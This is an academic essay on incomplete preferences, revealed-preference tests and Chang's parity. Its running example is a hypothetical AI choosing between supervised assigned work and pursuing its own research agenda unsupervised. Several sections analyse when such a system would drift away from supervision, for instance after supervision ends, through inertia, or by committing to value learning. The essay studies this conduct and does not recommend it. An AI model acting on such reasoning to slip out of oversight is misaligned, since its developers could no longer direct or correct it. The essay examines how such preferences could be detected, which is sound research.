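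This way of filling a gap can violate independence. An agent with no information about an event may, by symmetry, be indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Independence would then require the agent to be indifferent between either bet and an equal mixture of the two. But the mixture has an expected payoff of 1/2 whether or not the event happens, so a cautious agent prefers it to either bet.

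The cautious ranking can also turn a strict preference into a tie. Compared with a sure loss of 1.2, B is equally good if p is 0.3 and better at every higher probability, so the agent's first ranking strictly favours B. The cautious ranking depends only on the worst case, so it ranks the two as equal. It is therefore not always a completion of the first ranking. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that the same trade-off arises for a broad class of incomplete preferences.

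Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Caution is much more demanding than Consistency, and that many people find it unreasonable to judge options by their worst case. An agent could instead settle on one probability from the set. Any value above 0.375 would favour B and any value below it would favour A, so the gap in the agent's preferences doesn't determine which option it will come to prefer.

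### What the status quo is once B becomes available

If the system has a gap between A and B, and A is the status quo, Bewley's inertia assumption implies that it will stay with A. In Bewley's first version, the status quo is the agent's existing plan, so a system that planned to finish its assigned project would continue it. This version applies only if B comes as a complete surprise, and a system trained on text about autonomous AI may well have considered something like B already.

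Bewley's second version allows the agent to foresee new options, but his proof that inertia is compatible with a good plan assumes that the new options' payoffs add to those of the old ones. B doesn't fit this assumption, because the system can't spend the same hours on both its own agenda and the assigned project.

The plan must also remain feasible. If B becomes available because supervision has ended, supervised work is no longer an option. The system could continue the same project without a supervisor, but that is neither A nor B, and inertia doesn't make it the status quo. The models of Ortoleva and of Masatlioglu and Ok also require the status quo to be an available option. Without a status quo, the system in the example would choose B if it used a probability of 0.5.

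B can sometimes be the status quo. Suppose the system finishes a project overnight, receives no new assignment and starts on a question of its own. In the morning the developer offers it supervised work. The expected utility of returning to A, relative to continuing with B, ranges from −5.2 to 1.2. The system has the same gap as before, but inertia now keeps it at B. The developer would have to make A better by more than 5.2 to bring the system back. If A had been the status quo, a sure improvement to B of just over 1.2 would have drawn the system away. Under the cautious rule, the system returns to A as soon as the developer offers it, because that rule doesn't depend on what the system is already doing.

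Bewley thought his first version of inertia would be hard to test on people, because an experimenter cannot easily create a true surprise or change what a subject sees as the starting point. Developers have more control over an AI system and could train it to continue assigned work whenever it has no preference. Its tendency to stay with A would then come from the training, since having no preference between A and B is equally compatible with choosing B.

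## Telling indecision from indifference by observing choices

If a system doing its assigned, supervised work (A) always continues when offered the chance to set its own research agenda unsupervised (B), it may prefer A, or it may have a preferential gap between A and B and a habit of continuing what it is doing. Its choices would be the same in both cases. A system that sometimes chooses A and sometimes B provides more evidence, but only to an observer whose theory of choice allows preferential gaps, which the standard theory does not.

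### Why the standard theory finds no gaps

Economists describe an agent's behaviour with a choice correspondence, a rule C that assigns to each menu S of options the set C(S) of options the agent might choose. This set contains at least one option and may contain several. An observer could build C(S) by offering the same menu many times and recording every option the agent chooses.

The usual consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose the agent has chosen X from a menu that also contained Y. The axiom requires that whenever it chooses Y from a menu containing X, it is willing to choose X from that menu too. Choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking puts exactly the chosen options at the top of each menu. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen are usually cited for this central result, which *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization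 by a Preference* (2023) restates.

An agent that satisfies the axiom always looks as if it has complete preferences. If it takes both A and B from the same menu, the two must tie for first place, and the economist records indifference. If an agent violates the axiom, no complete ranking fits its choices, and it counts as inconsistent. Danan (2005) pointed out in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we already assume the preferences are complete.

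Adding A+, the slightly better version of the supervised work, shows what this reading leaves out. The table lists what a system might choose from each menu if it strictly prefers A+ to A and has no strict preference between A and B. In the last column, the system's preferential gap between A and B also holds between A+ and B.

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between B and both A and A+ |
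|---|---|---|
| A+, A | A+ | A+ |
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A+, A, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The columns differ only where the menu contains both A+ and B. The choices in the last column violate the weak axiom. The system takes B from the full menu and sometimes takes A when B is available, so the axiom requires it to be willing to take A from the full menu too, but it never does, because A+ is there. Taking only A+ from the full menu would still violate the axiom, since the system has also taken B when A+ was available.

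### Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, disputed the common belief that the preferences an agent reveals by choosing must be complete. They replaced the usual condition with the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority:

If a menu contains X, and for each option Y that the agent chooses from that menu, the agent has chosen X from some menu that also contained Y, then the agent must be willing to choose X from the first menu too.

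The old axiom required X to be choosable if it had matched at least one of the chosen options in this way. The new axiom requires this only if X has matched all of them. A has matched B but never A+, so the system may leave A out of its choices from the full menu.

Eliaz and Ok proved that choices obey this axiom exactly when they are the maximal options under some transitive preference, which may be incomplete. An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. This is weaker than requiring the option to be at least as preferable as every other. When the agent has a gap between A and B, neither option on the menu {A, B} meets the stronger requirement, but both are maximal. Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, describes the resulting pattern: the agent strictly prefers no available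 option to a chosen one, and strictly prefers some chosen option to each rejected one.

If the set of options is finite, we can infer the agent's preference from its choices with a short argument. Let X ≻ Y mean that the agent always chooses X from the pair {X, Y}.

1. If the agent chooses X from a large menu, it is willing to choose X from any smaller menu that contains it. It has already chosen X with all those options available, so the axiom applies.
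2. Strict preference is transitive. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. By step 1, the agent can take neither Y nor Z from the menu of all three, so it takes only X. If it sometimes took Z from {X, Z}, then Z would have matched the only option chosen from the larger menu, and the axiom would require the agent to be willing to take Z there as well. It isn't, so X ≻ Z.
3. The chosen options are exactly the maximal ones. By step 1, an option that the agent chooses from a menu is choosable from every pair within it, so nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it. Conversely, a maximal option is choosable when paired with each of the others, and the axiom then makes it choosable from the whole menu.

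The argument uses choices from every menu, including pairs and triples. Three options form four menus of two or more, but ten options form 1,013.

### When two unranked options count as indifferent

These steps identify strict preferences, but they don't show whether two options without a strict preference between them are equally preferable or unranked, because maximality permits choosing either option in both cases. Eliaz and Ok added a condition called regularity, which Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) state in terms of third options in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if and only if every third option it strictly prefers to one is also strictly preferred to the other, and every third option worse than one is also worse than the other. If the agent has no strict preference between X and Y but a third option compares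 differently with each, the agent has a preference gap between them. At most one regular preference fits a given set of choices.

A+ separates A and B because the system strictly prefers A+ to A but not to B. A− also separates them because the system prefers A to A− but doesn't prefer B to A−. The separating option serves the same purpose as the small improvement in the earlier test.

Without such an option, regularity classifies the pair as indifferent by default. If A and B were the only options, for example, an agent with a gap would make the same choices as an indifferent agent. Adding a third option may not help. In the earlier example with scores for usefulness and learning, five small improvements made the supervised work better than B. An observer who added only that version would see the system prefer it to both A and B, and would miss the gap. The classification therefore depends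 on which options the experiment includes.

### Other ways to produce the same choices

The theorem depends only on whether an option is choosable, not on how often the agent chooses it. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply it to choice frequencies by counting every option with a probability above zero as choosable, and they warn that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for the interpretation. In one of their examples, a person picks X over Y 99% of the time. By this criterion, the person has no strict preference, though a mistake or a change of mood is a more natural explanation for the remaining 1%. Such slips could also hide a preferential gap. If the system takes A over A+ once in a thousand trials, the observer can no longer infer the strict preference that was supposed to reveal the gap between A and B, unless they decide how many slips to ignore.

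Slips and deliberate experiments are sometimes easy to detect. If a system ranks B first, A+ second and A third, but occasionally tries its second choice, it will sometimes take A when offered only A+ and A, which a system with the gap pattern in the table never does.

Fluctuating preferences are harder to distinguish from a gap. Amos Tversky noted in 1969 that people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. Cailloux and Destercke report that he attributed this to momentary variation in how people evaluate the options. Suppose a system has a complete ranking every day, with B at the top on some days and at the bottom on others, and A+ always above A. Over many days, its choices from the four menus in the table would match those of a system with a gap.

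Adding the poor compromise from the earlier example, which scored 3 on usefulness and 4 on learning, can separate the two. A system whose weight on usefulness varies from day to day would take the compromise over A when the weight is below 1/3 and over B when it is above 4/5. It would never take the compromise from a menu of all three, because no weight is both below 1/3 and above 4/5. That violates the axiom of non-inferiority, whereas a system that follows maximality could take the compromise from the full menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid find more generally that only some models of randomly varying utility fit an incomplete preference.

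The theorem also assumes that the agent sometimes takes each option its preferences permit, so a habit of continuing assigned work would hide a gap completely. Varying what the system is doing when the offer arrives might expose such a habit.

### Experiments on people

Laboratory studies rarely repeat every menu often enough to build a choice correspondence. Most instead give subjects some way to avoid choosing, and try to rule out indifference as the reason subjects use it.

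Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete*, let subjects choose between a lottery and a sure amount, or pay a small cost to postpone the choice to a later session. Someone indifferent between the two gains nothing by waiting and should not pay. Subjects did postpone, and the economists concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But a person with a complete ranking might also pay to wait if they expected to learn something or change their tastes. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the conclusion assumes a link between incompleteness and a preference for flexibility.

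Their own experiment comes closer to the pattern with A, A+ and B. Subjects chose between two urns, both containing 100 balls, each red or black, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. The first urn's composition was known and went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, five balls at a time. The second urn's composition was unknown and stayed the same. A middle option, worded as "I am indifferent between the two urns", left the choice to a fair random device.

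Five more winning balls make the known urn strictly better, so someone who is indifferent in one row should have a preference in the next. Most theories with complete preferences therefore predict that people will use the middle option at most once. Someone with Bewley preferences, whose probabilities of winning with the unknown urn range from 0.3 to 0.7, might use it in every row where the known urn's chance of winning is in that range. About half the subjects used it more than once. Hardly anyone did so when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, which suggests that the repeated use was not due to carelessness.

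Some subjects may have preferred the coin toss as a hedge against the unknown urn. Such a person can have complete preferences if they violate certainty independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), therefore added an experiment to distinguish this explanation from incompleteness. It attributes the repeated randomising to incomplete preferences in some subjects and to a liking for randomisation in others.

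In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants directly how they ranked gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Each participant compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, and could rank one above the other, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used them to estimate each person's preferences, predicted what that person would choose in a question they never faced, and paid them according to that choice. The estimates excluded "don't know" answers.

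Among the participants, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have distinguished this answer from indifference. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. "Don't know" answers also tended to involve gambles with very different payoffs, while ties involved closer ones. When the probabilities were known, 37% of new participants still reported a gap in their preferences at least once, so the gaps seem to come mainly from tastes rather than uncertainty about the odds.

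In a separate round, held before this one for some participants and after it for others, the same people had to give one of the two strict rankings. In 14% of the cases where they stated a strict preference in the free round, they chose the other gamble in the forced one. When Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as hidden gaps, they find incompleteness in 98% of participants. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because complete but noisy preferences could produce a similar one. If each of 40 strict answers had an independent 14% chance of reversing, more than 99% of people would reverse at least once. The questions with the most reversals were also those where other people most often said they didn't know (correlations of about 0.8). This is better evidence, though people with complete rankings would also make more mistakes on difficult questions.

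People chose less coherently when they were forced to answer. Intransitive patterns made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% when people could report a tie or a gap and only strict preferences were counted. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes et al., 2022) found a similar effect with real goods. When subjects could pay a little to put off choosing a headset until the end of the session, 35% did so, and active choices were more consistent than choices made without the option to defer. For most of the subjects who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences fitted their behavior better than the standard model. In that model, a person chooses an option only if they prefer it to all the others, and otherwise defers. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) represents such a refusal to choose as an empty choice, which reveals a gap without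 the need for a third option.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Georgios Gerasimou, 2021, revised 2025) reports an experiment in which subjects could select several options at once. Stable preferences, possibly with ties or gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often take varying answers to the same risky choice as evidence against stable, complete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism to identify choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain. They found some such choices, and conclude that people randomise because of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

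*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. These data are a problem for Eliaz and Ok's theorem as a description of people, because strict preferences that obey their axiom must be transitive. Existing theory allows preferences to be both incomplete and intransitive, but nobody has yet put such a model into the usual expected-utility form and tested it.

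### An option offered once or only described

Cettolin and Riedl could offer the unknown urn 21 times because it cost at most €15 per subject. An observer can find a gap between A and B only if the agent chooses more than once from menus that contain B and its preferences don't change between choices.

It takes at least two choices involving B to show that a system has a gap between A and B rather than being indifferent. Suppose repeated trials without B have established that the system always takes A+ over A. If it then takes A over B once and B over A+ once, no fixed complete ranking can explain both choices, because A would have to be at least as preferable as B, B at least as preferable as A+, and A+ better than A. If the system's preferences are transitive and neither choice was a slip, it must have a gap between A and B.

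One of those two choices requires the system to take B. If the developer can't revoke B afterwards, the order of the offers matters. A system that takes B at the first offer won't face a second, and its one choice is compatible with a strict preference for independence, indifference or a gap. If it takes A first and B later, the developer discovers the gap only once the system is working unsupervised. If it declines B both times, it may prefer supervision, or it may have a gap and have chosen A so far.

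Tests on language models use hypothetical choices, which are easy to repeat because B is only described, not granted. But a system that answers "B" doesn't get B. Its answers could reveal a gap between the descriptions without showing that the same gap exists between the options themselves. Nielsen and Rigotti also predicted choices that their subjects never faced, but they based their predictions on other gambles of the same kind, with payoffs that the subjects understood.

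In a variant with 200 new participants, the researchers hid some of the payoffs. When asked to compare a gamble paying $14 or an unknown x with one paying $14 or an unknown y, 36% said they didn't know how they ranked the two, and 51% called them equal. Calling them equal was reasonable, because participants knew exactly as much about x as about y. A system that has done A many times but has never done B lacks this symmetry. It also lacks a known range of possible results, whereas the participants knew that each hidden amount lay between $0 and $20.

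## Parity: Chang's fourth relation between options

A preferential gap is a fact about an agent's attitudes. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that something similar can be true of the options themselves. Two options are "on a par", in her terms, when they are comparable in value but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity. If A (supervised work on an assigned project) and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised) were on a par, a system with no preference between them might be judging them correctly.

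Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides Chang's case for parity into three parts. Chang argues that some items are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, that these items are still comparable, and that such cases are not explained by vagueness. Philosophers such as John Broome reject the last claim and hold that it is merely indeterminate which of the three usual relations applies.

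### Neither better, worse nor equal

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each seems better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she uses a simpler example, a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet in which all that matters is how good each tastes to you now. Her small-improvement argument has three premises and two conclusions:

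1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. Therefore, the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good.
5. Therefore, the plain pie is not better than, worse than or equally as good as the sorbet.

This is the small-improvement test applied to value instead of preference. Step 4 relies on the principle that equally good items can replace each other in any comparison. If the desserts were equally good, replacing the plain pie with the sorbet in premise 2 would contradict premise 3.

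Every comparison in the argument must be made with respect to the same consideration, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Taping a dollar to a Fabergé egg improves it for an agent that wants money, but doing the same to the pie doesn't make it tastier. Similarly, extra computing time makes A+ better than A only if it bears on the consideration we are using to compare supervised and unsupervised work.

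One objection to premises 1 and 3 is that one option is better but we don't know which. Chang designed her dessert example to answer this objection. You have first-personal authority over how things taste to you, so once you have tried both desserts, you have all the information you need. In choices where we lack this authority, she argues, we need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence given what is at stake. You can be confident enough that you switched off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, but you would need to be much more confident that you hadn't left a baby in the car.

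Neither reply helps much with B. A system that has never set its own agenda lacks the relevant experience, like someone who has never tasted the sorbet. Because the stakes of lasting independence are high, the system would also need strong evidence to be practically certain that B is neither better nor worse than A. A and B might be on a par, but ignorance would explain the system's hesitation equally well.

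Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject the argument's conclusion in *The Case for Comparability* (2023). They argue that all comparative expressions, including "better" and "more creative", obey a comparability principle: if such an expression applies to two things, one of them has at least as much of the quality as the other. They say we need this principle to explain why many ordinary inferences are valid. If they are right, Chang's three premises cannot all be true. If neither dessert were better, they would have to be equally good, so the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet.

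### The chaining argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz also uses the small-improvement argument, but concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang responds to this view with her chaining argument.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), describe how Chang's argument for parity begins. Talentlessi is an imaginary composer with very little creativity. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a sculptor can be compared with a composer. Chang then imagines a sequence of composers from Talentlessi to Mozart, each slightly more creative than the last in one respect. She holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable items incomparable, so Michelangelo is comparable with every composer in the sequence, including Mozart. Since neither Michelangelo nor Mozart is more creative than the other, and they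 are not equally creative, they must be related in a fourth way, which Chang calls parity.

Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a pile of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "is comparable with" is also vague, and that Chang's argument relies on this vagueness. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that the expression is precise. But if it is precise, someone who believes in incomparability can say that comparability ends at an exact point in the sequence, and Chang needs an independent reason to deny this.

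Sets of utility functions show how such a point could arise. In the earlier example, B scored 2 for usefulness to the developer and 8 for how much the system learns. Suppose some supervised work scores 1 for usefulness and 3 for learning, so B is better on both. If the work's usefulness rises to 2, B is still at least as good on both. If it rises to 3, each option is better on one score. This small improvement turns the system's preference for B into a gap, because comparing the options now requires weighing usefulness against learning. Talentlessi may likewise be easy to compare with Michelangelo only because he is worse in every respect. Chang can reply that the last step leads to parity rather than incomparability, but the scores are the same under both descriptions, so the example doesn't favor either.

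Chang also argues for comparability from the way people make hard choices. People sometimes conclude, apparently rationally, that they have most reason to take one of two options, even though neither seemed better at first and the two did not seem equal. Raz offers an explanation that does not require the options to be comparable. A pear and a banana might be incomparable, he says, but wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang objects that if the desire was relevant to the choice, it should already have counted when we compared the fruits, so Raz counts it twice. If it was not relevant, she says, Raz has replaced the original choice with a different one.

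Chang thinks a rational choice requires a positive comparison between the options. A follower of Raz could answer that it requires only a reason for the chosen option and no overall reason against it. Maximality is similarly permissive. Someone who rejects Chang's requirement can accept the small-improvement argument without positing a fourth relation.

### A difference that favours neither option

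Values differ in quality as well as quantity, so Chang classifies comparisons by whether the difference between two items favours one of them and whether its size is zero. The size need not be measurable in units. Each relation has its own appropriate response. Chang suggests that parity seems puzzling because people assume that values work like weights or lengths, where one quantity must be more than, less than or equal to another.

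| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Size of difference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Above zero | Choose the better option |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Above zero | Commit to one, or drift into it |
| Incomparable | No difference to assess | None | Plump for one |

Picking and plumping are both arbitrary ways to choose. A person picks after concluding that the options are equally good, but plumps without any conclusion about how they compare. Chang therefore classes picking as a rational response and places plumping outside rational agency.

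Chang considers two items on a par if they have very different qualities but are in the same "neighbourhood" of value overall. For example, one student essay may be original but poorly developed, and another solid but unoriginal, and both may deserve a B. Chang acknowledges that one B essay can still be better than another, so neighbourhoods must sometimes be narrower than grades. She does not say exactly where their boundaries lie, which anyone training a machine to recognise parity would need to know.

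Parity is symmetric, but nothing is on a par with itself. It is also not transitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. Parity can also arise within a single criterion, such as tastiness, so assigning one number to each criterion, as in the example with usefulness and learning, would not capture every case.

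### Rabinowicz's permissible preferences

The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested defining value relations by the preferences that people rationally must or may have. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, developed this idea into a formal model. Let K be the set of all permissible preference orderings, some of which may contain gaps. Then:

- X is better than Y if every ordering in K prefers X to Y.
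- X and Y are equally good if every ordering in K is indifferent between them.
- X and Y are on a par if some orderings in K prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X.
- X and Y are incomparable if every ordering in K has a gap between them.

Mixed cases are also possible, because each ordering in K can rank X above Y, rank Y above X, rank them equally or leave a gap between them. At least one of these four must occur for any pair, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. Four of them include both opposing preferences and therefore count as parity.

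Gert's own model gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference and treated one option as better than another if its whole range was higher. This fails for a simple set of four options. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, but both versions of A are on a par with both versions of B. For A to be on a par with B+, the top of A's range must reach the bottom of B+'s range, which is above the top of B's range. The top of A's range must therefore be higher than the top of B's. By the same reasoning, for B to be on a par with A+, the top of B's range must be higher than the top of A's. These cannot both be true. Rabinowicz's model needs only two permissible orderings to represent the case: A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B and B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A. Chang also proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) that ranges of this kind cannot represent parity.

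In Rabinowicz's model, a small improvement to one of two options that are on a par can make it better than the other. In the earlier example, A is better than B when usefulness gets more than 5/8 of the weight, and A+ is better than B when it gets more than 1/2. If the permissible weights on usefulness run from 0.55 to 0.7, A and B are on a par, but A+ is better than B. If they run from 0.4 to 0.9, B is on a par with A, A+ and A−.

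A common objection is that preferring one option seems to involve judging it better, and someone who recognises that two options are on a par can't consistently make that judgment. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) accepts that his model faces several objections and tries to avoid them by reinterpreting preference. The conflict disappears if a preference can simply be a stronger liking or a disposition to choose. But then a preference no longer shows which option the agent thinks is better.

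### From the value of options to a system's preferences

Rabinowicz's set of permissible orderings resembles a set of utility functions, but it describes the preferences an agent is permitted to have, while a set of utility functions describes the preferences it does have. A system can therefore have complete preferences over options that are on a par. If any weight on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.9 is permissible, a system that uses 0.8 and prefers A to B is not making a mistake, and neither is a system that uses 0.5 and prefers B to A. A system can also have a gap in its preferences between two options when one is better, because it has misjudged them or does not care about what makes that one better.

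Neither parity nor a gap in a system's preferences implies the other. To infer a system's attitude from the value of A and B, we must assume a standard for comparing them. By usefulness to the developer alone, A scores 5 and B scores 2, so A is better. A developer concerned only with safety may also consider A better, and would treat a gap as a failure to recognise this. We must also assume that B's value is settled enough to compare with A's, and that the system's attitudes respond to that value. Even then, we would need to know whether the system already has one of the permissible preferences. Training could have given it a gap, or a preference, for reasons unrelated to the value of either option.

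### Committing, drifting and picking

Chang's account of hard choices depends on a distinction between two sources of reasons. A person choosing between law and philosophy has *given* reasons, which do not depend on their will, such as the financial security of law and the intellectual excitement of philosophy. If these reasons are on a par, the person can create a *will-based* reason to become a philosopher by committing to intellectual excitement. They may then have most reason to choose philosophy. Another person with the same given reasons might commit to financial security and have most reason to choose law.

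Picking an option arbitrarily does not create a new reason to choose it. A system that flips a coin between A and B and takes B has no more reason to choose B after the toss than before. If it could instead commit to the learning that B offers, it would gain a new reason to choose B.

For Chang, a commitment is an act of willing something to be a reason, and she thinks that people shape their own identities through such acts. Commitments are internal and can end at any time, whereas a promise requires someone else to accept it. A commitment also differs from a resolution to follow a plan, and Chang denies that it is just a belief, desire, intention or policy.

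An agent can also drift into an option without committing to any of its features, as when someone studies law because it is the easiest path. *Hard Choices* treats drifting as rational. Yet Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that flipping a coin to settle a hard choice is never "intrinsically permissible", meaning permissible because of how the options compare. The distinction between drifting and flipping a coin is hard to maintain, since both are ways of choosing without committing and neither goes against the agent's given reasons. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sees nothing wrong with choosing arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

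### Hard choices in AI design

Most machine learning trains a system to improve a single number, such as a reward. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that parity limits what such systems can do, because giving each option a single number cannot represent two options as on a par. He applies this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's values by observing their choices and inferring a reward function. If people form some of their preferences only when they choose, there may be no complete reward function to infer.

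Goodman uses fairness in hiring as one example. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three plausible conditions for fair predictions are generally incompatible. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But Kleinberg and colleagues' result shows only that the definitions conflict. One of them could still be better overall, so the claim of parity needs a further argument.

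Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that because parity is not transitive, training data would have to record it separately for each pair of items, as with data about who loves whom. The example with two scores suggests that this isn't always necessary, because comparing each option's own scores produces a non-transitive pattern without any data on pairs. Finding suitable scores is still difficult. As Laitinen and Sahlgren point out, value doesn't always increase in step with measurable features. A tenth car, for example, adds much less to its owner's life than the first.

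Chang's proposal for AI design is called the Parity Framework. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025) reports a talk in which Chang argued that current AI design makes two mistakes about human values. It replaces values with measurable proxies, such as job applicants' similarity to existing employees, and it assumes that one option must be better than another or equal to it. She recommended specialised systems that process information about values directly and recognise hard choices, so that a person can make them. She argued that a machine might predict which option a person would commit to, but that machine and human values will diverge if the person hasn't actually committed.

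Wang distinguishes two problems with using AI agents for hard choices. The identification problem is that they cannot recognise options as incommensurable, his term for options with a preferential gap between them. One standard method combines several objectives into a single score, which rules out such gaps. Another, Pareto optimisation, keeps an option unless an alternative is better in one respect and no worse in any other. But this groups hard choices with easy ones. For example, it can keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better as a dessert. Pareto optimisation also cannot distinguish hard choices from indifference.

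Wang sketches a solution based on a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. An AI agent would contain several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. The agent would prefer an option if every model scored it highest, and would identify the choice as hard if different models scored different options highest. This set of reward models is similar to the set of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues studied, but it is a design for a machine rather than a description of preferences.

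However, the reward models may disagree about an option like B simply because none of them has any relevant evidence. If they had learned only from supervised work, they might extrapolate to B differently, and the agent would then identify the choice as hard even if one option were better. Wang insists that uncertainty and incommensurability are different, but the disagreement alone would not show which one the agent faced.

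Wang's resolution problem is that an agent that identifies a hard choice would still need to form a preference through deliberation. He argues that current AI agents can't do this because they can't change their objectives as autonomously as people can. Some systems modify their own reward models, but they do so within learning procedures that people designed. Giving them more freedom could make their choices harder to explain and allow their goals to diverge from ours. He notes that resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes to an agent's objectives, but he doubts developers could easily enforce the limit.

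Wang also criticises Chang's proposal that a machine should stop and wait for human input whenever it meets a hard choice. He says she doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means or explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on simpler algorithms that don't. Waiting for a person would also defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which has to make many decisions quickly. A large language model can already describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as playing the role of a decision-maker. More fundamentally, Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and Wang argues that no known AI responds to reasons.

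The last criticism applies to using parity to describe an AI system's own attitudes. It is weaker against Chang's proposal to involve people, because that proposal only requires the system to detect choices that those people find hard.

### Could a trained system commit?

Cheng reports Chang's view that machines can never replicate human commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots lack the necessary will and authority. They also argue that designers cannot solve the problem by committing in advance. A robot programmed always to choose P over R may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. They suggest that the robot could call its user each time, though this would limit its independence.

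The fact that people designed how a system learns does not by itself show that the system cannot commit. People also commit using capacities they did not choose, and a child raised for one purpose can still commit to another. Wang replies that people do not usually change their aims to serve the purposes of a higher authority, whereas AI systems change theirs within a framework designed to serve people. This difference would be smaller if a system set its own agenda without supervision, though people would still have designed how it learns. The objection that AI systems lack a will or cannot respond to reasons is more fundamental, and would apply whoever controlled the system.

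A trained system could still do something like committing. It might record in its memory that learning matters to it and give learning more weight from then on. If its preferences had left A and B unranked, this change could lead it to prefer B. Observing the change would not show that the system had created a reason, since Chang denies that commitment is just a policy or intention. But a developer trying to predict the system's behaviour would need to know about the change either way.

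If a system could commit in Chang's sense, knowing its given reasons would not always be enough to predict its choice, because two systems with the same given reasons could commit to different options. Her theory also limits what commitment can justify, since will-based reasons can settle a choice only when the given reasons are on a par. If the given reasons favoured supervised work, committing to independence would not make B the better choice, but a system might still act as though it had.

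## Gaps, vague preferences and options an agent has never represented

An agent can have a preferential gap only between two options it represents. If a system's model of its choices does not include setting its own research agenda unsupervised, it has no gap between that and supervised work on an assigned project. Likewise, someone who has never heard of chess has no gap between two chess openings.

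A system that represents only A and its slightly better and worse versions, A+ and A−, can rank all three and so have complete preferences. An observer who adds B to the list without checking whether the system represents it will find that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds and record a gap. The small-improvement test won't reveal the mistake, because the system has no preference between B and A+ either.

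Even if a system represents B, it may have a vague preference rather than a gap, in which case it is indeterminate which ranking it has.

### Broome's case for vagueness

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) that when neither of two options seems better and they don't seem equal, it is vague which is better. His topic was value, but he meant the argument to cover comparatives in general, including "redder than", so it should also apply to "more wanted by the system".

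Broome uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. We can make a vague word such as "tall" precise in many ways, for example by requiring a height of at least 180 or 182 centimetres. Each precise version is called a sharpening. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. For a vague preference, each sharpening is a complete ranking.

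Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), illustrates Broome's argument by comparing a job in philosophy with banking jobs that pay between $10,000 and $1 million a year. The philosophy job is clearly better than the worst-paid banking job and clearly worse than the best-paid one. Suppose there is a zone in between where it is false that either job is better and false that they are equally good. The argument then runs as follows:

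1. The zone has blurred edges, so for some banking job near the top it is indeterminate whether the job is in the zone or above it.
2. It is therefore indeterminate whether this banking job is better than the philosophy job.
3. It is false that the philosophy job is better, because that is false both in the zone and above it.
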